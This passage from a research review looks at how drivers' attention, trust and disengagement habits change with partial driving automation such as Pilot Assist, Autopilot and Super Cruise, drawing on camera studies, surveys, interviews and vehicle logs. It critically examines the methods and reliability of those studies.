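| 30% | 84% | 2.8 |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities when a behaviour is rare, but much larger when it is common. If drivers did something 10% of the time in manual driving, they could not be 12 times as likely to do it with the system on, because that would be 120% of the time.

Hands-free driving was rare enough in the Volvos that the two ratios were similar. But "12 times" is still misleading without the starting figure, because even in the last two weeks the drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about 94% of their time with Pilot Assist.

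The figure of 12 was also wrong. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo video, recoded all of it and published a correction. IIHS now says that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat*, however, gives an odds ratio of about 17 for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks, and 9.6 for the last two weeks compared with the first two. IIHS therefore seems to have mixed up the two comparisons in its correction.

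Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 17, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3.4 to 88. The analysed recordings from the last two weeks contain only about an hour of Pilot Assist driving across all ten people, so 6.2% of it is less than four minutes. The trial is good evidence that hands-free driving increased in this group, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

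### Two more groups

*Rinse and repeat* also covers two later groups of drivers, who borrowed the same cars after software updates. The distraction figures in this table again cover tasks that use eyes and hands.

| | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Pilot Assist driving analysed, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 18.0 hours |
| Pilot Assist driving analysed, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 7.9 hours |
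| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

The 2017–18 drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel, but in the last two weeks they spent far more time on things like eating and grooming. That result comes from little more than half an hour of Pilot Assist driving. From the start, the 2018–19 drivers were distracted for almost a third of their time with Pilot Assist, about twice as much as in manual driving.

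Several things may explain this early distraction. After the 2017 update, the steering stayed on in places where it had previously cut out, such as motorway exits without lane lines, so drivers had fewer reminders of the system's limits. In training, the earlier groups heard mainly about where the system did and did not work, while the 2018–19 drivers heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The researchers had also begun requiring recruits to commute at least 100 miles a week on motorways. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software explained the differences.

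*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system performs well may have led to distraction sooner. The hours in the table support this. Over the month, the 2016–17 drivers averaged about 16 minutes each of analysed Pilot Assist driving, while the 2018–19 drivers averaged nearly three hours, so a typical 2018–19 driver may have had more practice after a few days than a 2016–17 driver had after four weeks.

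The two patterns could therefore be the same process at different speeds. The heavy users' cautious phase may have ended too soon to show up in a comparison of two-week periods. Plotting each driver's distraction against hours of use would test this. Alternatively, these nine people may simply have been more easily distracted, or the training may have encouraged them to relax.

### Reminders over a month of Autopilot

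Mueller and colleagues looked more directly at what drivers learn from attention reminders. Their 14 drivers, all new to partial automation, covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. At the time, the Model 3 checked only for force on the steering wheel and did not use its cabin camera for Autopilot. A reminder began with a silent message and a flashing light on the centre screen. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and withheld Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which the researchers call a lockout.

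The researchers coded video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. In the 98% of cases that ended at the first stage, drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before the reminder. This fell to 56% during the reminder, because many looked at the screen, and recovered to 74% afterwards. Drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time before the reminder and 35% after it. The time they spent on activities unrelated to driving barely changed, from 26% to 23%.

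The reminders therefore affected where drivers put their hands more than where they looked. But in 37% of the cases, drivers took both hands off the wheel again within the ten seconds, and they did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
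| Driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Escalation fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to drivers learning to respond faster, since a response at the first stage ends the sequence. But first-stage reminders became only about 0.4 seconds shorter on average, and drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put a hand back in week 4 as in week 1. The main change must have been that drivers less often left a reminder unanswered for a long time.

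Part of that change may have come from drivers' curiosity wearing off. In the first week of NHTSA's four-week study, some drivers deliberately ignored requests to hold the wheel to see what the car would do. If the Tesla drivers did the same, some of their early escalations were deliberate tests rather than lapses.

Fewer escalations do not necessarily mean that drivers are paying more attention. Suppose a driver has one lapse of 40 seconds in the first week and ten lapses of 8 seconds in the fourth, each ending with a prompt response to a reminder. Escalations fall from one to none, but total inattentive time doubles. The ten short lapses may still be safer than the long one, because the chance of missing a hazard grows the longer a driver looks away. Mueller and colleagues found signs of both fewer escalations and more inattention. Around first-stage reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage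 points more of their time looking away from both the road and the screen in week 4 than in week 1, and 9 points more on activities unrelated to driving.

The number of first-stage reminders also understates how much hands-free driving increased. In week 1, four in five reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. These were false alarms, which torque sensors often produce. By week 4, more than half went to drivers with both hands off. Multiplying the reminder rates by these shares shows that reminders to hands-free drivers rose from roughly 50 per 1,000 miles to roughly 190. The total rose by only about a quarter because false alarms became less common.

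The study did not examine what drivers did between reminders, so it cannot show whether they were more distracted over whole trips. In about a third of cases, the video was also too poor to code where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

The results for lockouts are even weaker. Four drivers had 16 lockouts between them, and one driver had 12 of those, so the fall from nine in week 1 to one in week 4 mostly reflects one person's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter misuse, but in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the first reminder began. Some may have been distracted, while others may not have noticed the message or understood that the car required more force on the wheel.

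Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, referred to the study at a meeting about two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise (Wu, 2026, *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*). BlueCruise allows hands-free driving, so its drivers adapt to different reminders, and the Tesla figures may not apply to them.

### Does being recorded change how people drive?

Cameras do not stop drivers from misbehaving, since recordings show them using phones, driving hands-free and, in one case, steering a Volvo with a leg. But researchers cannot tell from the recordings how much more of this would have happened without cameras. Having a researcher in the car probably influences drivers more, and it does not always make them more cautious, because some participants in the Volvo test-track experiment took the setting as a sign that they were safe.

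Getting used to the camera also complicates studies of change over time. If drivers gradually forget about it, they will become more distracted from week to week even if automation has no effect. Getting used to a borrowed car could also increase distraction.

The same camera recorded manual driving in the same car, which helps test whether distraction rose because drivers forgot the camera. Among the 2016–17 Volvo drivers, distraction rose by 13.1 percentage points with Pilot Assist and by 4.7 points in manual driving. Among the 2017–18 drivers, it rose by 17.3 points with Pilot Assist and fell by 3.2 points in manual driving. Forgetting the camera could therefore explain only a small part of the change in these two groups. The 2018–19 drivers' distraction rose slightly more in manual driving than with Pilot Assist, so their small increase over the month may have had nothing to do with automation.

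The Autopilot study has no such check because it covered only the moments around reminders. Tesla could provide one by comparing reminder rates in the study cars with rates in new customers' cars that run the same software but have no research cameras.

### A longer study that found little change

*Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) followed drivers in the Netherlands who drove an instrumented car for one month without automation, then used the automation as they wished for about two more months. The researchers recorded 20 drivers but could determine the state of the automation only in the Teslas and BMWs, which left ten drivers. Neither use of the automation nor the measure of attention changed much over the later period.

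That measure was weak, however. The researchers could not track gaze reliably, and software that inferred it from head angle was right only 69% of the time, so they measured how widely drivers turned their heads. This misses glances drivers make by lowering only their eyes. The researchers also compared three-week blocks, so they could have missed changes within the first few drives.

The first month, when participants drove only manually, was still a useful baseline. Once automation was available, drivers turned their heads more widely when driving manually than they had in that month, perhaps because they chose to drive themselves in situations that required more looking around, such as changing lanes. Automation appeared to reduce how much drivers looked around compared with this later manual driving, but combined steering and speed control made no significant difference to how widely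 they turned their heads from side to side compared with the first month. The Volvo trials had no such month, so their manual figures may also reflect the situations in which drivers preferred to take control.

It is unclear how long a study needs to be. Stapel and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control settled within 3.5 hours of use, and other research in which users were still refining their knowledge of its limits after ten months. If learning takes 3.5 hours, most of the Volvo drivers were still learning when they returned the car.

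Newer studies cover only slightly longer periods or use other methods. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* repeated its tests after six to eight weeks of driving, and *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (2026) used interviews. Mueller and colleagues wrote that MIT was following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer, because observing new users for a month could not show whether their habits had settled.

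Longer studies will face more software updates. Volvo dealers installed two during the S90 trials without the researchers requesting them, and the paperwork gave so little detail that a researcher had to take a test drive to find out what had changed. The Teslas ran 12 software versions during the reminder study. If a driver becomes less attentive in the sixth month, just after an update, the cause could be habit or the new software. Researchers could help separate the two by starting new drivers at intervals, so that beginners and experienced users drive with the same version at the same time, but this would require many more than ten drivers.

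## What surveys and interviews reveal, and how reliable the answers are

Cameras can show that drivers let go of the wheel more often after a month of using partial automation, but researchers have to ask drivers whether they think this is safe. Surveys and interviews have revealed beliefs and reasons that logs and video can't capture, though some answers contradict each other and a few are hard to believe.

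### What regular users think is safe

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, report a 2021 IIHS-funded survey of 604 American drivers who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist, a Nissan system that requires hands on the wheel. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they felt comfortable letting the car drive itself while they didn't watch the road, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users, although none of the three systems can safely drive unsupervised. Most of those who did had free-flowing motorway traffic in mind.

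| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Think texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |

A warning about the dangers of texting may have little effect on drivers who agree that texting is generally dangerous but believe the system in their own car makes it safe.

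The difference between the groups could come from the cars' designs or from the people who drive them, and Mueller and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two effects. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, while ProPILOT Assist keeps steering alongside a driver who steers within the lane, which may remind drivers that they are still involved. The drivers also differed in age, with about 61% of the Super Cruise users being 55 or older, compared with 31% of the Autopilot users.

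The drivers also answered in different ways, with nine in ten Super Cruise users responding by telephone and two-thirds of Autopilot users responding online. People are often less willing to admit bad habits to an interviewer than in an online survey. If that happened here, the true figure for Super Cruise would be even higher than 53%.

### Why drivers switch the system off

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users. All had Autopilot, and 82% also used FSD Beta, an early version of FSD that Tesla was then testing with customers. They used the answers to two of the interview questions: whether and why drivers switched each system off, and when the systems switched themselves off. They sorted these answers into five groups.

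| What the reason concerns | Examples |
|---|---|
| The driver's own state | Tiredness, hurry, enjoyment of driving, frustration, embarrassment |
| How the car drives | Sudden braking, jerky steering, a wrong lane, an expected failure, a bad software update |
| Other people | A nervous passenger, an impatient driver behind, a reckless driver nearby |
| What the car detects about the driver | No response to reminders, speeding, too hard a tug on the wheel |
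| Conditions | Snow, missing lane markings, sharp bends, roadworks, busy junctions |

Some of these reasons would be hard to guess from a recording. Several drivers switched FSD Beta off when they were tired, because they found supervising it more demanding than driving. The Uber driver who dozed off with FSD on had done the opposite. One driver saw a woman and her dog at a corner and switched it off, expecting the car to miss them but make an embarrassingly bad turn. Another driver's wife had threatened divorce if he used it again with her in the car. That car's log would show only that he used the system on some trips and not on others.

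In interviews, drivers also described turning the automation off by accident. They tugged the wheel to register on the torque sensor and sometimes pulled too hard, occasionally in the middle of a bend. A log would record this as the driver taking over by steering.

Many drivers took over because they expected the car to fail, and some admitted that they did not know whether it would have. One driver who feared a head-on collision thought the car would probably have corrected itself, but was not willing to find out. These accounts explain why the drivers acted, but they are not evidence that the cars were about to crash.

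The interviews took place between February and June 2022, and Tesla has since rewritten much of the software, so complaints about the car's left turns across traffic may be out of date. Embarrassment, hurry and nervous passengers probably depend less on the software version.

### Why drivers leave it off

Some drivers avoid turning the system on. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) asked 35 American drivers about avoiding the system and about switching it off. They grouped the answers into nine themes under three headings: the driving task, the driver and the surroundings.

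Some drivers wanted a route past woods or attractive houses rather than the quickest one. Drivers found that adaptive cruise control made more work for them in cities, because they had to switch it back on after every stop sign. Some thought the car took bends too fast, and others thought it waited too long at junctions and annoyed the people behind.

The themes about drivers were control, knowledge, trust and responsibility. Feeling responsible can make drivers reluctant to use the automation even if they trust it. Drivers knew that the law held them responsible for the car's mistakes. But when the interviewers asked them to imagine a more automated car for which they had no legal responsibility, some still preferred to do the driving themselves near other people. They would feel morally responsible for an injury, so more reliable software might not change their minds.

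Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios treat driving with a system off mainly as a loss of safety, because the system then cannot help. That worry is reasonable for automatic emergency braking but less convincing for partial automation, whose safety benefits Mueller and colleagues describe as uncertain. Drivers most often wanted control near schools, roadworks and pedestrians, where a good supervisor may be right to take over.

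### Who agrees to be interviewed

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through Reddit, Discord, Tesla forums and other social media. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), which analyses the same interviews, reports that 91% of the participants were men and 30% were engineers. The participants had used Autopilot for more than two years on average.

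Like the enthusiasts in the MIT study, these drivers may know the software's weaknesses unusually well. They may also cause more switch-offs, since some test each update on the same stretches of road. Owners who tried Autopilot once and disliked it are unlikely to be on a Tesla forum.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios recruited participants through an agency instead of the forums, and just over half were women. But they required more than six months' experience of using speed and steering assistance together, so their study of why people avoid these systems excluded anyone who had avoided them from the start.

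Such samples are much better for showing that a reason exists than for estimating how common it is. If 5% of drivers have a particular reason for switching off, and all of them mention it, a random group of 35 drivers has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.95³⁵) of including at least one of them. Even a biased sample can show that some people switch off out of embarrassment. Neither paper gives the share of drivers with each reason, and a share calculated from these samples would not apply to drivers in general.

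Small samples can also miss reasons. Nordhoff and De Winter kept a sub-category only if it had at least five mentions. A reason that applies to 5% of drivers would apply to fewer than five people in about 41% of random samples of 103.

Drivers in both groups of interviewees mentioned being in a hurry, the pleasure of driving, roadworks and the opinion of other motorists, which makes these reasons more credible. Agreement among the papers on the 103 Tesla users adds little support, because those papers describe the same people.

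### Memory and wording

One interviewee doubted that FSD Beta could run for ten minutes without a switch-off. At that rate, half an hour of use a day would produce more than 700 switch-offs in eight months, about as long as the participants had been using it. The interviews averaged 78 minutes and covered many other subjects, so nobody could recount every switch-off. The drivers described those that were frightening or recent, or that made a good story.

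Even a vivid quotation may not describe a single event, because Nordhoff and De Winter sometimes combined sentences a driver said at different points in the interview. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a category, but such quotations cannot show the order in which the driver noticed, decided and acted.

Drivers also cannot explain a switch-off they missed. The Department for Transport describes a French simulator study in which 38% of the drivers in one hands-on group did not know that the system could deactivate itself. These drivers had ignored the signal or mistaken it for something else.

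Other errors come from how questions are asked. In the IIHS survey, 38% of Super Cruise users said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on, and 9% said they did so with it off. These answers imply that at least 29% groomed themselves more often with the system on. But only 11% chose grooming when asked directly which activities they did more often with it on, so at least one set of answers must be wrong.

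Ten per cent of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system on, but 6% said they did so with it off, when nothing was steering the car. Some of the 6% may have meant nodding off for a moment, and others probably misread the question, clicked carelessly or were joking. The same could be true of the 10%, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people sleep with Autopilot on.

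Mueller and colleagues found another misunderstanding because they let drivers answer in their own words. They asked whether the system had ever shut off and would not come back on, meaning a lockout for ignoring reminders. Twenty of the drivers who said yes described something else, such as a shutoff in bad weather or a brief pause while they steered. If the researchers had asked only a yes-or-no question, they would have counted these as lockouts.

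Drivers may not know which assistance functions their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that, according to published equipment lists, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance. The share of owners who didn't know may be higher, because every car in the sample had both functions, so anyone who guessed "yes" was right.

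Drivers can also mean different things by words such as "safe". Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the Tesla interviews for passages in which drivers discussed both a manoeuvre and their feelings about it. Drivers felt safe in 26 passages about braking, but in seven of those the car had not braked as the driver wanted. One of these drivers felt safe because he or she kept a foot near the accelerator and could override any sudden braking. On a survey's rating scale, this alert driver would get the same score as one who felt safe because the car never seemed to make mistakes.

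### Answers that make the driver look good

Drivers know they are supposed to watch the road, and the Tesla users gave their answers on a recorded video call, so there is reason to doubt those who describe themselves as attentive. There is more reason to doubt such claims after a crash, when drivers may face blame. Admissions of inattention are more believable because few people would invent a bad habit when talking to a researcher, though some might on a forum where members enjoy pushing the car to its limits.

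Ninety per cent of interviewees agreed that Autopilot was a "hands-on feature", but several were frank about how they used it. One who agreed reported holding the wheel on the highway only "to appease the system". This driver would have answered correctly in a survey that tested only knowledge. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that drivers who understand a system correctly do not necessarily use it properly.

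The form of the question may also have encouraged agreement. The interviewer presented a statement and then asked, "Is that correct?" 75% said yes to the statement that there were no safety issues with Autopilot, but some may have done so out of politeness or a tendency to agree. Presenting the opposite statement to half of the participants would have shown how much this affected the answers.

### Rated understanding and tested knowledge

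Asking drivers how well they understand their car is quicker than testing them, but in America the two methods do not seem to give the same result. Mason, Carney and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users*, tested 2,529 adults on adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. The top-scoring and bottom-scoring quarters rated their own knowledge about equally, and the top quarter said they were less familiar with the systems and trusted them less.

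Mason and colleagues also grouped people by knowledge and confidence, and those with weak knowledge and high confidence reported using the systems the most. Experience had apparently made them more confident without making them better informed, perhaps because the systems work well enough on most trips that drivers rarely see their limits. In the comparison of high and low scorers, both groups tended to know what adaptive cruise control does but differed in whether they knew what it cannot do.

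The Department for Transport cites two more studies in which drivers rated their understanding highly and then did badly on a test, especially on the system's limits. It contrasts them with a study of Chinese users, whose self-rated familiarity broadly matched their tested knowledge.

Part of this disagreement may come from two meanings of "consistent". Suppose three drivers rate their knowledge at 60, 80 and 100 out of 100, then score 30, 50 and 70 on a test. All three overrate themselves by 30 points, but their ratings put them in the right order. A researcher who compares the ratings with the scores point for point will report overconfidence, while one who compares only the rankings will report that self-ratings are a good guide to knowledge.

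The Chinese study found that people who called themselves more familiar were more likely to belong to one of the better-informed groups. People in that study could still have overrated their knowledge in general, but the finding conflicts with Mason and colleagues' result, in which self-ratings also ranked people wrongly. Differences between the samples may explain the conflict. The Chinese researchers included only owners who had used an advanced system, and they discarded 268 responses from people who failed an attention check or answered too fast. They also suggested that advertising and driving culture might matter. Until someone gives the same test in both countries, it is risky to use self-ratings in place of a knowledge test.

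Tests have their own weakness, which is that a driver can score well by agreeing with everything. Huang and He (2023), in *Using Sensitivity and Bias in Signal Detection Theory to Predict Proportion Correctness*, recommend separating real knowledge from this habit. If H is the share of true statements a driver accepts and F the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A hypothetical test might contain 20 true and 10 false statements about what a car can do. The measure d′ is how well a driver tells the true statements from the false ones, while c is negative for drivers who lean towards answering yes. Both are calculated using the function z, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

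| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False statements accepted | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct answers | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| d′ | 0 | 0.78 |
| c | −1.28 | 0.14 |

Both drivers score 63%, with 11 wrong answers each. But driver A's errors are much more dangerous, because driver A cannot tell the car's real abilities from imaginary ones and believes it has nearly all of them.

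### Do people know why they acted?

Drivers who are honest and remember perfectly might still give the wrong reason for what they did. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in a 1977 paper, "Telling More Than We Can Know". In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

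Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the mental process behind a choice. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause and sincerely believe they are remembering it. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as the people who were in it. On this view, self-reports are correct mostly when the real cause is also the obvious one.

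Drivers have many chances to make such errors. A driver may move a foot because the gap ahead is closing slightly faster than usual. When asked about it later, the driver may remember a lorry and say that the car handles lorries badly.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) and later in a book. They agreed that people make up explanations, but argued that this depends on what the researcher asks and when. In their account, people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, if they are asked during a task or just after a short one. They cannot report what they never attended to, and the shoppers had no reason to attend to position. People who are asked later, or asked for general reasons, guess at what they can't remember or never noticed.

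Ericsson and Simon also accepted that people stop paying attention to steps they have practised often. An experienced driver may correct the speed slightly without noticing, and so have nothing to report, much as two drivers in the Volvo experiment did not know that they had steered.

For studies of drivers, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Both give reason to distrust answers to "Why do you disengage Autopilot?", because answering requires a theory about hundreds of past events. "What did you notice just before you braked?" is a better question, because it concerns something the driver may have had in mind. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also suggests a check that nobody made with the ADAS-TO clips. Researchers could ask drivers for their reasons, then ask strangers to guess those reasons from the video. If the guesses match the drivers' answers, the drivers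 may be right, but their answers add little to the recording.

Researchers can test drivers' explanations more firmly by changing the supposed cause. For example, if drivers say they intervene because the car follows too closely, researchers can lengthen the gap on randomly chosen days and see whether those drivers intervene less.

### Shortening the gap between act and answer

Drivers can think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds as they drive, which removes the delay between having a thought and reporting it. The Department for Transport lists this among the methods in its real-world studies. Ericsson and Simon advise having people voice their thoughts without explaining them, since having to explain can change how they perform the task. Thinking aloud can also affect supervision, because talking about the road gives a bored driver a reason to look at it. Drivers may fall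 silent in an emergency, when their thoughts would be most useful.

Watching video of their own drive afterwards reminds drivers of details they have forgotten, without disturbing the drive itself. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees did this unprompted after FSD Beta swerved hard enough to bend the driver's wrist. The driver checked the dashcam recording for a person or an animal in the road and found nothing.

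But a recording can also replace a memory. Drivers who see a cyclist on the screen may come to believe they saw the cyclist at the time. To limit this, a researcher can ask for the driver's account first, then play the clip without pointing anything out, and keep the accounts from before and after the clip separate.

A short question in the car can follow every intervention within seconds. Schwager and colleagues' Porsche drivers gave thousands of reasons in a week this way, far more than anyone could collect by interview. But the question arrives when the driver has just taken control and may be busy. Drivers also tire of it, as the random answers to Tesla's question suggest.

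Tesla's four options (Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical) match the interview findings only loosely. A driver who takes over because a passenger is frightened could choose Preference or Discomfort. No option suits a driver who accidentally tugged the wheel too hard, or one who is too tired to supervise. The voice note could capture all of these reasons if the driver records one and somebody analyses it.

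Tesla does not appear to have published a breakdown of the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how often drivers call an intervention critical or how many skip the question. The Porsche results are unusual in being public, as no other car maker seems to have released comparable answers from customers.

Both the Porsche recordings and Tesla's question leave out the occasions when the driver does nothing. A car could cover some of these by picking a few moments at random and asking the driver about them at the next stop. If a lorry had cut in two minutes earlier and the automation had stayed on, for example, the car might ask what the driver had noticed about the traffic. A driver who did not mention the lorry might have forgotten it or might not have been watching.

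## Combining sensor records with interviews

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars recorded drivers for months and then interviewed some of them about patterns in the data. They wanted to learn the drivers' reasons, which logs don't record, without relying on drivers to remember details that the logs had captured.

### What the logs of 109 cars left open

Orlovska, Novakazi and colleagues fitted recorders to 127 cars for *Mixed-Method Design for User Behavior Evaluation of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), and 109 of the cars delivered data between July 2017 and March 2018. Volvo employees drove some of the cars, and others were taxis or courier vehicles. The cars were in Europe (mostly Sweden), China and the United States. The recorders captured every activation of adaptive cruise control and of Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, along with speed,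 position, time and weather.

Drivers used Pilot Assist about ten times as much on trips over 50 km (12.2%) as on trips of 15 km or less (1.2%). For adaptive cruise control, the figures were 52.4% and 6.5%. Some drivers' requests for Pilot Assist succeeded more often than others', although conditions were roughly the same.

The researchers drew four hypotheses from the logs but could not settle any of them. The first was that drivers approach long trips in a different frame of mind. On long trips they often turned the assistance on within the first 15 km, which they rarely did on trips of 15 km or less. Perhaps they expected to get tired. But the difference may instead come from the roads, since a long trip may lead straight to a motorway and a short one may never reach it. Comparing the same driver on the same stretch of road at the start of long and short trips would help to separate these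 explanations.

The second hypothesis was that frequent, poorly explained switch-offs discouraged drivers from using the system. The system usually switched back on by itself, but a driver who sees it going on and off may decide that it is unreliable. A log can show that someone used the system less after a month with many switch-offs, but that may be because the driver changed route.

The other two hypotheses were about skill. Drivers who rarely use Pilot Assist may never learn how it works, and experienced drivers may know when to turn it on. Suppose the system activates on nine of one driver's ten attempts and four of another's ten. The first driver may understand the system better, or may commute on roads with clearer lane markings.

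Orlovska and colleagues proposed an explanatory sequential design, in which researchers analyse measurements and then interview selected participants to explain the patterns. The researchers first use a short questionnaire to find out who shares the car and who is new to the system. They then record the driving, sort the drivers into groups and base the interview questions on the differences between the groups.

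After the interviews, the researchers return to the logs. If a driver reports switching the system off before roundabouts, for example, the researchers can look up every roundabout in every driver's data and count how often this happens. If drivers mention something the recorder missed, the researchers can record it in the next round.

### Seven months of driving in 132 cars

Orlovska, Novakazi and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Effects of the driving context on the usage of Automated Driver Assistance*. They recorded 132 cars from April to October 2018. The drivers all worked for Volvo, used the car as their main vehicle, and had about three weeks to get used to it before recording began. A trip ran from starting the engine to switching it off. Drivers used adaptive cruise control on 24.7% of trips and Pilot Assist on 9.5%.

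Volvo's developers had no target for how much people should use the systems, so the researchers grouped drivers by comparing them with the average.

| Group | Drivers | Trips with adaptive cruise control | Trips with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use (a few activations at most) | 10 (7.6%) | Almost none | Almost none |
| Low (more than 5 points below average) | 52 (39.4%) | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle (within 5 points of average) | 46 (34.8%) | Not given | Not given |
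| High (more than 5 points above average) | 24 (18.2%) | 54.6% | 32.8% |

Trip length again made a large difference. The figures for medium trips in the next table are approximate, calculated from the other rows and the overall averages, assuming that every trip counts equally.

| Trip length | Share of all trips | With adaptive cruise control | With Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 km | 73.7% | 14.1% | 4.7% |
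| 15 to 50 km | 19.7% | About 45% | About 19% |
| Over 50 km | 6.6% | 81.2% | 33.9% |

The overall averages are low largely because most trips are short. Trip length may also partly determine which group a driver falls into. Someone with average habits who commuted 60 km each way would use Pilot Assist on about a third of those trips, much like the high-use group, without being any keener on it than other drivers.

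But long commutes cannot fully explain the high use. The high-use drivers also used Pilot Assist on smaller roads, where bends are sharper, and at low speed on short trips. Such trips made up 5.0% of all their trips, compared with 0.1% for the low-use group.

It is not obvious which group behaved better. Volvo advised against using Pilot Assist in cities, in heavy traffic, on winding roads and on motorway ramps, so the low-use drivers, who kept mostly to motorways, followed the instructions more closely. Orlovska and colleagues describe these drivers as reluctant to experiment and as missing benefits of the newer software, which could also handle queues. That view makes sense for a company that wants people to use its product, but a safety regulator might prefer the way the reluctant drivers behaved.

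### Trip 5301

Trip 5301 in the data shows how much a log can reveal about what a driver wants. The driver started the engine at 16:42 and switched it off almost 97 minutes later, at 18:19. Pilot Assist first came on at 17:07. It came on four times and was active for about 46 of the remaining 72 minutes.

Orlovska and colleagues assume that the driver began to want Pilot Assist when they first activated it. On that assumption, the driver wanted it for 72 minutes and had it for 46 of them. They conclude that conditions were unsuitable in the other 26 minutes.

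That may be right, and the comparison is more informative than the share of the whole trip (47%) because it leaves out the 25 minutes before the driver showed any interest. The same calculation for two more of this driver's trips gives a different result.

| Trip | Before first activation | From first activation to end | Pilot Assist active | Share of time after first activation | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
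| 5301 | 25 min | 72 min | 46 min | 63% | 4 |
| 5470 | 6 min | 27 min | 21 min | 78% | 2 |
| 5293 | 16 min | 38 min | 35 min | 91% | 4 |

Trips 5301 and 5293 both had four activations, but Pilot Assist was active for much more of the remaining time in 5293. The number of activations is therefore a poor measure of how well the system met the driver's wishes.

The assumption that the driver wanted to use Pilot Assist until the end of the trip is weak. The driver may have wanted it only for a motorway or a phone call, and then been happy to drive without it. The driver may also have wanted it before 17:07, if they spent the first 25 minutes waiting for a suitable road. The four activations may not reflect four decisions, since the system often recovers by itself and some of them may have required nothing from the driver.

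More detail from the log could answer part of this. The recorders separately captured when a driver requested Pilot Assist and whether it was active, in stand-by or off, but the published table does not distinguish stand-by from off. If it was in stand-by for most of the 26 minutes, the driver had probably left it on and was waiting for it to steer again. If it was off, the driver had probably chosen to do without it.

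Neither signal would show why the driver chose not to use it. Someone would have had to ask the driver, preferably the same evening with a map of the trip to hand. The interviews did not begin until December, more than a month after recording ended, and the paper does not quote any driver about this trip.

### What the drivers explained

The researchers interviewed 12 of the drivers, ten men and two women with an average age of 52. Each session, including a questionnaire, lasted about an hour. The interviewees ranged from someone who hardly used the systems to some of the heaviest users.

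Many drivers described the car speeding up when they wanted it to slow down. When a car follows slower traffic, the system holds it below the speed the driver has set. If the vehicle in front turns off the road, the system accelerates towards the set speed, even if there is a red light ahead. One driver needed a second or two to regain control. A log would show the car accelerating and the driver braking, but the driver could also have braked because of a hazard or a change of mind.

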